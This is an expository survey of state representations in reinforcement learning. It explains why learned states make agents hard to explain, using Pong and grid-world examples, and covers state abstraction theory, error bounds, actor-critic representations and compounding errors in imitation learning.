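# State representations in reinforcement learning: why they make agents hard to explain, and which assumptions make them generalise

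## Agents, states and what an explanation refers to

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a controller for a robot arm, or a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. The agent receives raw data, such as the pixels of a screen, and turns them into an internal summary of the situation. It uses this summary, called its state representation, to choose its actions.

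When a neural network learns the summary, the result is typically a list of hundreds of unlabelled numbers. Some researchers think this is the main reason such agents are hard to explain, because an explanation has to mention something about the situation and nobody can say which numbers stand for what. Others attribute the difficulty to different causes, such as the long chains of consequences that the agent's actions set off.

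### Pong as a decision process

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in that state. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

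In the Atari game Pong, for example, the agent controls a paddle on one side of the screen and the game controls a paddle on the other. A ball bounces between them, and each side scores when the other misses. The agent can move its paddle up, move it down or keep it still. Its reward is +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one and 0 otherwise. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the positions of the two paddles, about six numbers in total.

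A policy, written π, is the rule that chooses an action from the state. The agent's aim is a policy with a high expected return, where the return from time t is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when it first takes action a and then follows π. With γ = 0.99, a point that the agent wins 60 steps from now adds 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, to the current return. A state where the ball is heading past the opponent therefore has a high value well before the score changes.

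Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates Q from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the pair (s, a) slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This target includes the agent's own estimate for the next state, so the method is called bootstrapping. A deep Q-network does the same with a neural network instead of a table of values.

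So far we have assumed that the agent receives the state itself. In practice it receives an observation, here a screen image. Hausknecht and Stone pointed out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) that one image of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. When the ball is at a given spot in front of the agent's paddle, the image is the same whether the ball is approaching or moving away. The agent has to get its paddle into place at once in the first case but has plenty of time in the second. A policy that works from a single image must treat the two cases alike, and its value estimate can at best be an average over both. Such problems are called partially observable Markov decision processes. They add a set of observations, and a rule for how states produce them, to the five parts above.

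One common remedy is to feed the network the last four images together, so that it can compute velocity. Hausknecht and Stone could not identify any of the 49 Atari games in an earlier study that remained partially observable with four images. The other common remedy is a recurrent network, which carries numbers forward from one step to the next. To test it, they built Flickering Pong, in which the screen goes blank at each step with probability one half. A recurrent network that received a single image per step still played well, and it combined information from successive images, with individual units in its recurrent layer responding to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle or the agent missing it.

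### The encoder and the learned state

The encoder is the part of the agent that does this assembling. Echchahed and Castro write it as a function φ that maps a sequence of observations to a vector x_t of d numbers, the learned state. A second function computes an action, or a value, from x_t alone. In Hausknecht and Stone's network, an 84-by-84-pixel image passes through three convolutional layers, which pick out local visual patterns, and then through the recurrent layer. A final linear layer converts the recurrent layer's output into one Q-value per action. The convolutional and recurrent layers form the encoder, and the policy consists of the final layer and the rule of taking the action with the highest Q-value.

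The boundary between perception and policy is partly a matter of choice. End-to-end training from pixels to actions doesn't mark this boundary inside the network, and an analyst who drew it one layer earlier would count more of the computation as policy.

State representation learning trains the encoder deliberately, rather than as a by-product of learning to act. Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *State Representation Learning for Control*, define it as learning a mapping from the history of observations to a current state without access to the true one. The aim is a small set of features that change over time and respond to the agent's actions. A robot's camera delivers many thousands of pixels, for instance, while the task may depend only on the position of one object in three dimensions. The training signal comes from the observations, the agent's actions and, where available,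 rewards. Lesort and colleagues expect the features often to correspond to a physical quantity such as a distance or an angle, but note that several different representations can serve the same problem equally well. An encoder for Pong might keep the ball's height in one component or spread it across two hundred, and a suitable policy could play the same game with either.

Many current agents are language models that developers have trained further with reinforcement learning. Their observations are text, such as a request, a tool's output or an error message. Each action is the next piece of text, which may be a command to another program. The learned state lies in the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer from the whole text history so far. For an Atari game such as Pong, researchers can compare a learned state with the console's 128 bytes of memory, which fully describe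 the game. Nobody has a comparable description of the situation of an agent that is repairing a large piece of software.

### Interpretable models and added explanations

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between "interpretability" and "explainability", which many authors use interchangeably. In the survey's terms, a model is interpretable if a person can understand it by inspecting it. Explainability refers to explaining a model from outside, usually after training and often with a simpler model as a stand-in. For example, a rule that moves the paddle up whenever the ball is above it is interpretable, while a heat map of the pixels that most affect a trained network's output is an added explanation. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, prefer an interpretable model wherever one exists,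 arguing that added explanations are often incorrect or incomplete.

Explanations also differ in what they explain. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of interactions or a single action. A method that explains why an agent wins at Pong may be of no use for explaining why it just moved the paddle up.

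Glanois and colleagues adopt two tests for whether a model is interpretable from earlier work. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its computation, so a neural network with only a few units is simulatable but an extremely deep decision tree is not. A model is decomposable if each of its parts, including its inputs, makes intuitive sense, so even a very simple policy fails this test if its inputs are unintelligible.

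Rudin and colleagues reproduce a small decision tree that balances a pole on a moving cart, using the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and the velocity of the pole's tip. The tree is easy to read, and a plot of its decisions shows that it treats left and right differently. A tree of the same shape might balance the pole just as well using four unlabelled activations from an image encoder, but readers could not tell what its rules meant.

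### The case for the state as the central difficulty

People usually explain an action by saying "it did A because of X", for example "the paddle moved up because the ball was rising". For this to be true of a Pong agent, its learned state must carry information about the ball's direction, and its policy must use that information to choose the move. If either condition fails, the explanation is false of the agent, even if it describes the game accurately.

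Such failures happen in Pong, for example, where the game's program moves the opponent's paddle towards the height of the ball, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a trained agent whose heat maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. The agent beat its opponent easily but could not return the ball when the experimenters hid the opponent. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), such agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height, although the paper notes that a fall in performance on an altered game may also come from poor adaptation. If the diagnosis is right, the correct explanation of a move is "because the opponent's paddle was rising", not "because the ball was rising", and a heat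 map that highlights both does not show which is correct.

People explain an agent's actions by citing features of its situation, but a feature explains an action only if the agent represents and uses it. In a deep network the learned state has no labels, so someone has to work out what it contains before anyone can give such an explanation.

Several explanation methods assume that someone has already found a way to describe states in terms people understand. *Why?* (2021) requires each state feature to be one that a domain expert understands, such as the number of infected white blood cells in a task about choosing HIV drugs, and picks test problems that have such features. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) instead uses a set of classifiers to turn each state into yes-or-no statements for the user. This makes the explanation readable,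 but does not by itself show that the policy relies on the same distinctions as the classifiers.

Four works each support part of the argument, but none makes the full claim. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list state representation learning among the routes to a transparent agent, because a compact learned state can help people see how the agent interprets its observations and which features matter for control. They concede that such methods mostly serve technical experts and give end users little concrete explanation. Díaz-Rodríguez also co-wrote the 2018 overview of state representation learning, so the two works are not independent. Glanois and colleagues call intelligible inputs a first step towards interpretable reinforcement learning, and arguably a condition for understanding the decisions that follow. But they also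 require intelligible models of the environment and intelligible decision-making, and they treat the last as the core of their survey. Rudin and colleagues list "Can we simplify or interpret the state space?" as one of three open challenges for the field, and hope that a simpler state space would both speed up learning and help people follow the agent's decisions.

The fourth is Lee's (2022) doctoral dissertation from Brown University, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, which starts from the premise that people explain by means of counterfactuals, such as what the agent would have done if a particular enemy had not been there. Lee and colleagues tested such counterfactuals on deep Q-networks that had learned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They removed enemies, shifted one along its track, filled in parts of the maze or started the player somewhere new.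 The agents did far worse in many of these situations, often standing still until the episode ended, and consistently overestimated how well they would do. Performance was worst where the network's last-layer activations were furthest from any in training. When an agent fails like this in an altered situation, its behaviour there does not usefully answer the counterfactual question.

Lee attributes this to a failure of generalisation, which is only partly a problem with the learned state. Agents that began each training episode with 50 random moves earned almost twice the return of the standard agent in the altered games, so much of the failure came from what the agents had experienced. Lee's other example is harder to reconcile with the centrality claim. It uses a small grid world in which the agent stores a separate value for every square and needs no encoder. The agent learned the best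 route from its starting square, but from some squares off that route it would miss a reachable goal. Although the state was perfectly readable, asking what would have happened if the agent had been on a different square still gave misleading answers.

### Other places to put the difficulty

One rival view is that an explanation must account for what happens over time. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (AAAI 2026), Baier, Keane and colleagues observe that methods from image classification can reveal which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent would deal with the consequences. Suppose a Pong agent hits the ball with the edge of its paddle because the steep angle will draw the opponent out of position two returns later. A complete and readable list of the ball's and paddles' positions at contact would omit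 that reason. Rudin and colleagues also give long-term consequences as one reason reinforcement learning is harder to interpret than ordinary supervised learning, and ask for interpretable models whose explanations can capture them.

Another candidate is the trade-off between different rewards. Heuillet and colleagues describe a technique called reward decomposition, which splits the value of an action into a sum with one term for each type of reward:

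Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q_n(s, a)

Comparing two actions term by term shows what the agent stands to gain or lose by each. In a simulated moon landing, one such comparison showed that the agent preferred doing nothing to firing its main engine because it would avoid penalties, such as the one for using fuel. This explains the choice without naming any feature of the state, but it doesn't explain why the agent expected such large penalties for firing at that moment. That question is again about the learned state.

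The policy may also be too complicated to explain easily. Rudin and colleagues ask under what assumptions an interpretable policy exists that performs as well as the opaque one. They cite a method that expresses policies as short readable programs, which perform somewhat worse, and leave open whether the method was at fault or no short program would have done well. Much of the field's work seeks readable policies. Saulières lists 88 works that either learn one directly or fit a readable copy to an opaque policy. Even in classical planning, where the states are explicit and a solution is just a list of actions, Baier and colleagues point out that communicating a plan with hundreds or thousands of steps is not trivial. Finding a simple policy also depends on how states are represented. Rudin and colleagues note that decision trees over logical statements about the world have limited practical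 use until someone finds a way to extract those statements from raw data.

What an explanation should cover also depends on its audience. At a September 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, one working group agreed that explanations mostly exist to meet the user's need for information, as Baier, Keane and colleagues report in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*. An engineer may want to know which activation carries the ball's velocity. A regulator wants evidence that the system complies with the law, and a person affected by a decision wants to know whether it was fair. No single account of the learned state would satisfy all three, however accurate.

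These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the centrality claim has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that any explanation citing features of the situation requires a learned state that people can understand, and the rival views are compatible with this. The stronger version is that the state is the main obstacle, so most of the difficulty would disappear if the learned state were readable. The cart and pole example supports the stronger version, since readable inputs made the whole policy readable. The long plans and grid world examples count against it, since the state was readable from the start in both and explanation was still hard. But these are all small or hand-built problems, and none of them involves a learned encoder. A fair test would keep the task and the agent's behaviour fixed, change only whether people can read the learned state, and measure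 how much better they predict the agent's actions when they can.

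## What a state must preserve

An encoder usually discards information. A Pong agent plays just as well if its encoder ignores the colour of the paddles, but badly if it ignores the direction of the ball. Echchahed and Castro explain that a learned state with too much information slows learning, while one with too little prevents the agent from learning the best policy. How much an encoder can safely discard depends on what the state is for. Choosing a good action takes less information than predicting where it will lead, so a state that is sufficient for choosing actions may not contain enough information to explain them.

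### A ladder of abstractions

A state abstraction is a mapping φ that treats states s₁ and s₂ as the same state when φ(s₁) = φ(s₂). *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes five types of abstraction by what states must have in common to be grouped together. The types are ordered by strictness, so an abstraction that meets the requirement for one type also meets the requirements for all less strict types. In the table, Q* is the value function of the best possible policy.

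| Type | What states in a group share | What an explanation can still answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The reward for each action, and the probability of moving to each group | What happens next |
| Policy-value | Q^π(s, a) for every policy π and every action | How well the agent would do if it followed another policy |
| Optimal-value | Q*(s, a) for every action | How much worse each alternative is |
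| Action-and-value | A best action and its value | What to do, and what return to expect |
| Action-only | A best action | Only what to do |

Suppose a Pong agent has just moved its paddle up. With a model abstraction, an explanation could trace the ball's path to the paddle and show where the ball would have gone if the paddle had stayed still. With an optimal-value abstraction, it could show that moving down would have lowered the expected return by 0.8 points, but not why. An action-only abstraction of Pong needs just three groups of states, one each for "up", "down" and "still", so the only explanation left is the circular one that the paddle moved up because the state was one that called for moving up.

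*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, uses a small grid world to show how much each type of abstraction can leave out. The state has four parts: the agent's horizontal position, its vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another advances the counter for a fixed penalty. An optimal-value abstraction has to keep the colour, because the value of the colour-changing action depends on it. An action-and-value abstraction can drop the colour and keep only the position, and an action-only abstraction keeps just the horizontal position. If someone asked why the agent did not change the colour, only the optimal-value abstraction could provide a figure for the penalty.

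Standard planning methods and Q-learning can fail to find the best policy with an action-only abstraction, although standard planning methods find it with any of the other four types. Suppose an agent at a junction can go left to room B for no reward, or right to room C for a reward of 0.1. In each room the best action is to open a box, which gives a reward of 1 in B and 0 in C and ends the episode. Any other action gives a reward of -1. Since the best action is the same in both rooms, an action-only abstraction may merge them. Both turns then lead to the same merged state, which has a single value, so the agent goes right for the extra 0.1 and misses the reward of 1. The merged states can still express the best policy, but the agent cannot find it by comparing values. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search among policies directly may still work.

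### A loop of four states

In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) use the theory of abstraction to choose which human-readable concepts an agent should act on. Their smallest example has four states in a loop, numbered 1 to 4, and three actions: left, stay and right. Any action gives a reward of 1 in states 1 and 3, and 0 in states 2 and 4. The discount factor is 0.9.

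The best policy stays in state 1 or 3 forever, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From state 2 or 4 it first has to move, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The average over the four states is 9.5. The same arithmetic gives every optimal action value:

| State | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |

Suppose the agent can know only one fact about its state, either whether the number is even or whether it is divisible by 3. Both facts are equally easy to understand. Parity groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The rows within each group are identical, so the average return stays at 9.5. Parity is also a model abstraction here, because states in the same group have the same rewards and lead to the same groups.

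Grouping the states by divisibility by 3 leaves state 3 on its own and merges 1, 2 and 4. The agent must take the same action in all three merged states, although it should stay in state 1 and leave the other two. Its best choice is to keep moving in one direction, say right, until it reaches state 3, and then stay. The returns from states 1 to 4 are then 9.1, 9, 10 and 8.19, which average about 9.1. The largest loss is 0.9, in state 1, where the agent leaves a reward it could have kept collecting.

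Raman and colleagues measure the damage that a grouping can do by its abstraction error, the largest difference in the value of any action between two states in the same group:

ε = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|, over all actions a and all pairs s, s′ with φ(s) = φ(s′)

Parity has an error of 0. Divisibility by 3 has an error of 1.9, because staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2.

In this example, an explanation can be readable and true of the agent even when its state is inadequate. The agent does move right in state 1 because 1 is not divisible by 3. But an explanation in these terms cannot show that staying would have been better, because the agent's state does not distinguish the case where this is true.

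### How much the error bound guarantees

Exact abstractions are rare in large problems, where hardly any two states have identical values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allowed the optimal action values within a group to differ by up to ε. They proved that an agent that plans with the grouped states loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

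from any starting state, compared with the best policy. The proof has three steps. First, the action values in the grouped problem differ from the true ones by at most ε/(1 − γ). An action that looks best in the grouped problem can therefore be worse than the truly best action by at most twice that amount. Finally, the agent may make such a mistake at every step, and summing the discounted losses adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

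For the grouping by divisibility, the bound is 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380. The actual loss is at most 0.9, and no policy in this problem can lose more than 10, because 10 is the highest possible return. Each step of the proof allows for far more error than occurs. If the three merged states are weighted equally, the grouped action values are wrong by at most about 2.2, while the proof allows for an error of 19. The agent also takes a suboptimal action only once, because it then moves to state 3 and stays there.

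Abel and colleagues point out that the bound is meaningless once it exceeds the highest possible return, which is 1/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, action values on a scale from 0 to 10 must agree to within 0.05, and with 0.99, values on a scale from 0 to 100 must agree to within 0.005. Abel and colleagues' bound for approximate model abstractions, where ε limits the differences in rewards and transition probabilities, also grows with the number of states. Raman and colleagues apply the optimal-value bound to sets of concepts and think a tighter one would be hard to obtain. A designer who replaces a learned state with a readable one can rely on the theorem if the error is zero or tiny, but otherwise has to run the agent and measure the loss.

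### What the policy needs and what the value function needs

Many agents learn a policy (the actor), which chooses actions, together with a value function (the critic), which estimates returns. The two often share an encoder, although they do not need the same information.

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates the difference with two levels of Ninja, a game in which the agent earns 10 for reaching a goal that is always to its right. The opening screens show the same arrangement of objects against different backgrounds, and the best action in both is to move right. But a typical agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With a discount factor of, say, 0.99, the opening states would be worth about 7.9 and 6.1. The layout of the opening screen doesn't show how long the level is, so a critic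 can predict these values only by recognising the level, for example by its background. The background is then a shortcut feature, and a shared encoder makes it available to the actor too.

Their experiments supported this account. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels, using PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm. The value estimates of an agent trained on 200 levels of the game Ninja rose almost in a straight line as it approached the goal, as if they reflected the number of steps remaining. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend and played new levels better.

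Raileanu and Fergus then gave the actor and the critic separate networks. They trained the actor's network to predict advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, and discouraged it from encoding how far the episode had progressed. On a scale where PPO scores 100, the resulting agent scored 164 on new levels, against 152 for its strongest rival, although the rival did better on the training levels. They had made several changes at once, any of which could explain that result, so a comparison on four games that varied only the prediction target is better evidence. The agent did worse on new levels when the actor's network had to predict values instead of advantages.

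*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes the smallest ideal state for the actor and for the critic. In its example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns more for correct decisions, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The actor's smallest ideal state is an action-only abstraction with two values, "accept" and "reject", and it carries no information about what comes next. The critic's has one value for each possible return, which depends on how many parts remain. It does not reveal whether the current part is defective, so an actor that had only this state could do no better than reject everything. A state that preserves only the value is therefore not enough for choosing actions, and it has no place on the ladder.

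Trained networks moved in these directions. When Garcin and colleagues gave PPO separate encoders on Procgen, information about which training level the agent was in fell by 20% in the actor's learned state and rose by 35% in the critic's, compared with a shared encoder. Information about whether two learned states came from consecutive steps fell by 96% in the actor and rose by 324% in the critic. The actor's state also carried 37% more information about value, which does not fit the simple picture. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to a change in the observations the agent collected, since the actor's encoder extracted about the same share of the available value information as the shared encoder did.

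The two studies disagree about whether separating the actor from the critic is enough by itself. Raileanu and Fergus argued that an actor with its own network learns badly without a substitute for the critic's training signal, and cited earlier experiments in which such agents made little progress. In the 2025 experiments, PPO with separate encoders did better than PPO with a shared encoder on training and new levels, and beat a shared network with four times as many parameters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes shared encoders as common, since they save computation and can improve learning, but warns that the critic's training can make the shared state good for predicting returns but poor for improving the policy.

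The critic's forecast can therefore mislead as an explanation, because a display of the agent's expected return may reflect features that the actor never receives. The actor's own state may not support a prediction of what happens next, and training for reward does little to encourage this. Garcin and colleagues found no significant correlation between an agent's performance and how close its learned state came to being Markov, meaning that it contains all the past information that matters for predicting the next step. A person who asks what the agent expected to happen needs a state near the top of the ladder, but a successful agent's learned state may be near the bottom.

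### Why history belongs in the state

The abstractions in the ladder so far apply to states, but an agent under partial observability receives only observations. An encoder that reads one Pong image at a time merges an approaching ball with a receding one, and no later part of the network can separate the two cases. The abstraction error is then the largest difference in action values between them. To avoid this, the encoder must take as input the history h, the sequence of all observations and actions so far.

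Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, extend part of the ladder to histories. Their counterpart of the model abstraction is the self-predictive abstraction. It requires that the learned state z = φ(h) predict the expected reward and the next learned state as well as the full history does:

E[r | h, a] = R_z(z, a)

P(z′ | h, a) = P_z(z′ | z, a)

The second condition is not enough alone, since an encoder that always outputs the same number predicts its next output perfectly. They rank this type below the observation-predictive abstraction, whose learned state also predicts the next observation, and above the optimal-value abstraction, which now groups histories with the same Q*. As before, each type meets the requirements of the types below it, but not necessarily those of the types above it.

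They also prove that a state which preserves optimal values and predicts its own successor must contain the expected reward too. The reward is what remains after subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of the action:

R_z(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[max Q(z′, a′)]

In the four-state loop, for example, staying in state 1 has a value of 10 and leads to a state whose value is also 10, so the reward must be 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. A designer can therefore get a self-predictive representation by adding one prediction task to ordinary value learning. Some methods use bisimulation, a closely related condition, as a training loss.

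Ni and colleagues classify existing methods by the type of state each would learn if training fully succeeded. Recurrent agents that learn only from rewards, such as the one that played Flickering Pong, belong to the optimal-value type. Even a perfectly trained agent of this type might learn a state from which nobody could predict its next observation.

Control theorists use the term "information state" for a summary of the history that meets the two self-predictive conditions. Real encoders meet them only approximately. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) defines an approximate information state for problems in which the designer must guard against the worst outcome. For every history and action, the set of possible costs and next states computed from the compressed state may differ by at most ε from the set computed from the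 full history. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that the loss from planning with such a state is bounded, much like the theorem for grouped states. Its learning experiment was a toy problem, and it leaves large realistic problems to future work.

Ni and colleagues show that a state that predicts the next observation also predicts the next state if the encoder is recurrent, meaning that it computes each new state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. The proof does not carry over to transformers, the networks behind most language models, because they use the whole preceding text at every step and so can leave a fact out of one state and bring it back into the next. A language model that predicts text well may therefore have no single state that sums up its situation.

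A correct explanation of an action may also need to refer to past observations. An agent may turn left at a junction because of a sign it read 50 steps earlier. A heat map of the image at the junction cannot highlight the sign, because it is no longer in view.

### Abstractions built after training

Researchers can also group states after training to summarise a finished policy. This grouping leaves the agent unchanged, so it is meant to help people understand the policy rather than to help the agent make good decisions.

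*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) puts two states in the same group, or meta-state, if an agent following the policy is likely to travel between them. Within each meta-state, it picks out "strategic states", which lie on many of the policy's routes to other meta-states. On a grid of four rooms with a goal in one corner, the meta-states matched the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states were the doors. VIPER, an existing method that copies a policy into a decision tree, grouped the squares by action, and its groups were scattered across all four rooms.

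VIPER's groups are close to an action-only abstraction, so they specify the action on every square but are hard to describe. The rooms are easy to describe and show where the agent is heading, but they do not determine its action, since it must move up from some squares of a room and sideways from others.

Luss and colleagues tested whether explanations from strategic states or from VIPER helped people more. They trained two policies for a small version of Pac-Man, one to eat food and one to hunt the ghost. Participants saw explanations from both methods and chose which policy each one described, or answered "unclear". The researchers received 37 responses and removed 5 probable duplicates. Participants identified the policy significantly more often with strategic states than with VIPER (p = 0.01). They marked fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations as unclear, compared with more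 than 25% of the VIPER explanations.

This is evidence that people can recognise an agent's general aim from such groups. But the participants had technical backgrounds, they had only two policies to tell apart, and the researchers themselves designed the display for the rival method. The study also did not ask participants to predict the agent's next action, which would have been a harder test.

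*ASAP* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2023) groups states by which input features matter to the policy. It learns a set of "hyperstates", each with a mask that gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1. A low weight replaces the feature's value with its value at the start of the episode. The method trains the masks to remove as much of the input as possible while leaving the policy's choices almost unchanged. In Flappy Bird, where the player flaps to steer a bird through gaps between pipes, one hyperstate covered moments when the bird flapped to clear the first pipe. Its mask gave weight to the bird's rotation and that pipe's position, but not to the bird's vertical speed.

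Bekkemoen and Langseth ran two tests on the agents instead of a user study. In one, they replaced the policy with a single fixed action for each hyperstate to test whether the groups come close to an action-only abstraction. With 5 hyperstates, the simplified agent balanced a pole on a cart for the full 500 steps, as the original policy did. With 11, it averaged 458 in Flappy Bird, compared with 480 for the original. Groups formed from the activations of the policy network's second-to-last layer scored only 201 and 2 on these two tasks, although they did slightly better than hyperstates in two of the other three environments. Groups formed from state values scored 9 and 2, which is consistent with the assembly-line example, where the value alone did not determine the right action.

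The other test kept the original policy but masked its inputs. In Flappy Bird, the policy still averaged 492 with the new masks, while masks from three other methods reduced its score to 13 or less. This comparison favours the new masks because they were trained for exactly this purpose.

All five test environments had a small number of input features with known meanings, and the researchers chose the number of hyperstates by inspecting the results of several runs. They left user studies and image inputs to future work. The masks also apply only to the policy's inputs, so they show which measurements the policy depends on, but not how the network combines them or whether any part of its learned state stands for something a person could name.

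## How the agent's behaviour shapes what it learns to see

An agent's mistakes change what it observes next. Its learned state determines its action, the action changes the situation, and the encoder learns from the observations that follow. By contrast, a classifier that sorts photographs of cats and dogs learns from a collection assembled beforehand, so mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect which one it sees next.

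In Pong, for example, a ball that comes off the edge of a paddle travels at a steep angle. Suppose that early in training the encoder represents steep angles poorly, so the policy misses these balls. Each miss ends the rally and leads to a new serve, so the agent's stored experience contains many serves and misses but almost nothing about what happens after it returns a steep ball. The encoder and the value function need that experience to improve. If a random move returns a steep ball, the rally continues and the agent receives new kinds of observations, but this rarely happens at first. According to *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an agent that moves at random in Pong needs about 2,230 steps on average to win a point.

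The difference also shows in what the two systems minimise. A classifier minimises its average error over a fixed distribution of examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the total cost of a policy over T steps as

J(π) = T · E[C_π(s)], with s drawn from d_π

Here C_π(s) is the expected cost of the policy's action in state s, and d_π is the distribution of states the agent visits when it follows π. The policy appears twice because changing it changes both the agent's actions and the states in which it acts.

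### Errors that compound

The effect is easiest to calculate in imitation learning, where an expert demonstrates a task and the agent learns to copy the expert's actions. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats this as classification: the observation is the input and the expert's action is the label. Suppose the trained policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that

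J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

where π* is the expert's policy. If mistakes had no effect on later observations, the extra cost would be at most εT. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the two figures are 100 and 1.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why the bound grows with T². The probability that the first mistake occurs at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, this mistake takes the agent outside the situations that the expert demonstrated and it never recovers, so it incurs the full loss on each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Weighting these losses by their probabilities and summing over all t gives at most εT², and never more than T. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the sum is about 37. The theorem's bound of 100 is loose here and guarantees nothing, because the loss over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway. But 37 is still far more than 1, and Ross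 and colleagues note that in some problems the extra loss does grow with T².

DAgger trains the policy on the states that the policy itself reaches. The agent acts, the expert labels the visited states with the correct actions, and the agent retrains on all the data collected so far. If the policy errs with probability ε in its own states, then over T steps it earns at most uTε less reward than the expert, where u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. In Pong u is small, because a missed ball loses one point and play restarts with the next serve. For a car near a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than that of behavioural cloning. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, no method that queries the expert can beat behavioural cloning.

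Errors can also grow faster than the square of the number of steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) analyses actions that vary smoothly, such as steering angles, and constructs a case where a small deviation grows by a constant factor at every step until it reaches a limit.

These theorems are about actions, but the problem starts in the encoder. A skilled driver rarely drifts towards the kerb, so the demonstrations contain few images in which the kerb fills the windscreen. Training does not determine what learned state the encoder should produce for such an image. Checking an explanation of the policy against the demonstrations will also miss these cases, where the policy is most likely to fail.

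### Learning from another agent's experience

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested what happens when an agent's behaviour doesn't affect the data it learns from. They based the test on a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Held and Hein, who coupled two young animals so that both received the same visual input but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

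The 2021 version paired two deep Q-networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. One, the active agent, played Atari games. The other, the passive agent, did not play, but both trained on the active agent's experience, using the same batches in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately, even though the same data was sufficient for the active agent. Across 57 games, after 100 million steps, the two agents ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of the states that the active agent visited. Their value estimates were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took, but less similar for other actions.

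This is probably because only the active agent can test its own estimates. If it overestimates an action's value, it tends to try the action, receives less reward than expected and lowers the estimate. A passive agent can keep overestimating the same action because its partner rarely takes it.

Bootstrapping could also have been responsible, because an agent that trains towards its own estimates can amplify its errors. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent towards the active agent's targets. This stopped the passive agent from overestimating values relative to the active one, but closed little of the performance gap. In another experiment, they copied a trained agent, froze the original and continued to train the copy on the original's experience. The copy started with a good policy and data from that policy, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest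 games. This happened even without bootstrapping, when the copy learned to predict the returns the original had received. The copy predicted the values of common actions well, but its estimates for rare actions were poor enough to ruin its play.

When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. So although the loop spreads errors, it also supplies the data that corrects them.

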